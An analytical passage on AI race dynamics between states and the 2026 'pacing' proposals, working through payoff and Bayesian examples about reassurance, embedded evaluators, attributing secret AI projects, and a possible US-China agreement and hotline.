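Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that cooperation is in states' own interests because a race would increase the risk of catastrophe even for the winner. In the paper's final example, two states get 5 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Holding back is the better choice if the other state is more than one-third likely to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of these payoffs matters, not their size.

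The problem gets harder with more states. If there were five, and a single racer were enough to leave those holding back with a payoff of 0, each state would hold back only if it thought each of the other four was at least 76% likely to do the same. A state could therefore start racing because it suspected that some other state would, even if it didn't suspect any particular one.

### Signalling restraint

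A leading state could also give its rivals less reason to sabotage its projects. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave. It could also take steps that would make such a threat very difficult or impossible to carry out, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees.

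American promises are hard to believe because AI might make the United States so powerful that it no longer cared about its reputation. Its leaders or their aims could also change. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states can't trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. Patell and Guest agree that reassurance would probably fail if rivals were certain that the United States would be dominant and hostile, but they expect rivals to be less certain.

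Suppose a rival would start a preventive war if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that the United States would use AI to destroy its government. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power, it would have to be at least 90% sure of American restraint to refrain from attacking. If it thought there was a 50% chance that such power was possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if it was, 60% would be enough.

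Like denial, reassurance doesn't require the United States to know which rival is planning an attack, because it can reduce every rival's motive for sabotage. But the promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as part of American state power. If a company secretly broke a limit, rivals could therefore blame the government even if it knew nothing about the breach.

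### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, people inside the AI industry began to call for "pacing", which means slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary technical and political tools. The signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to control the pace at all, and they did not assume that anyone could already identify violators.

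In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. He proposed outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

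Embedded evaluators largely solve the problem of identifying a violator, because each one works at a particular company. They could also help clear the innocent. Suppose one of five companies has broken a limit and each is equally likely to be guilty. Four have evaluators who would notice a breach 90% of the time, and none of them reports anything. The suspicion of the fifth company then rises from 20% to

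1 / (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 71%.

If the evaluators notice only half of all breaches, the probability rises to just 33%. This is an inference from Bayes' rule, not a claim in Amodei's essay, but it suggests that innocent companies would have a reason to accept evaluators. The method fails if the violator is a secret project that isn't on the list.

The companies that would help enforce a slowdown are also suspects and competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A company's report about a rival deserves some suspicion because the two compete. If the company would report 90% of guilty rivals but also 45% of innocent ones, its report only doubles the odds of guilt. States have the same conflict of interest when they sabotage a competitor in the name of safety.

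Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) reports that a 14-day version of the speed limit already applies inside Anthropic. A national law can work with imperfect attribution because regulators know which large companies they oversee and can demand their records, but the law gives them no such access to a foreign project.

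Proposals for an agreement with China have to deal with that gap. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States and China use their AI dialogue to prepare ways of verifying compliance. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss pacing at their September meeting. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept permanent second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat could help bring China into an agreement, but it would be harder to use afterwards if the United States found signs of a secret project and couldn't tell whether China, a private company or a third country was running it.

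Amodei also welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help most with suspected sabotage, since a government that had lost a training run could ask questions before retaliating. Technical details would be more useful than a simple denial, especially if they showed that the same fault had disrupted Chinese systems.
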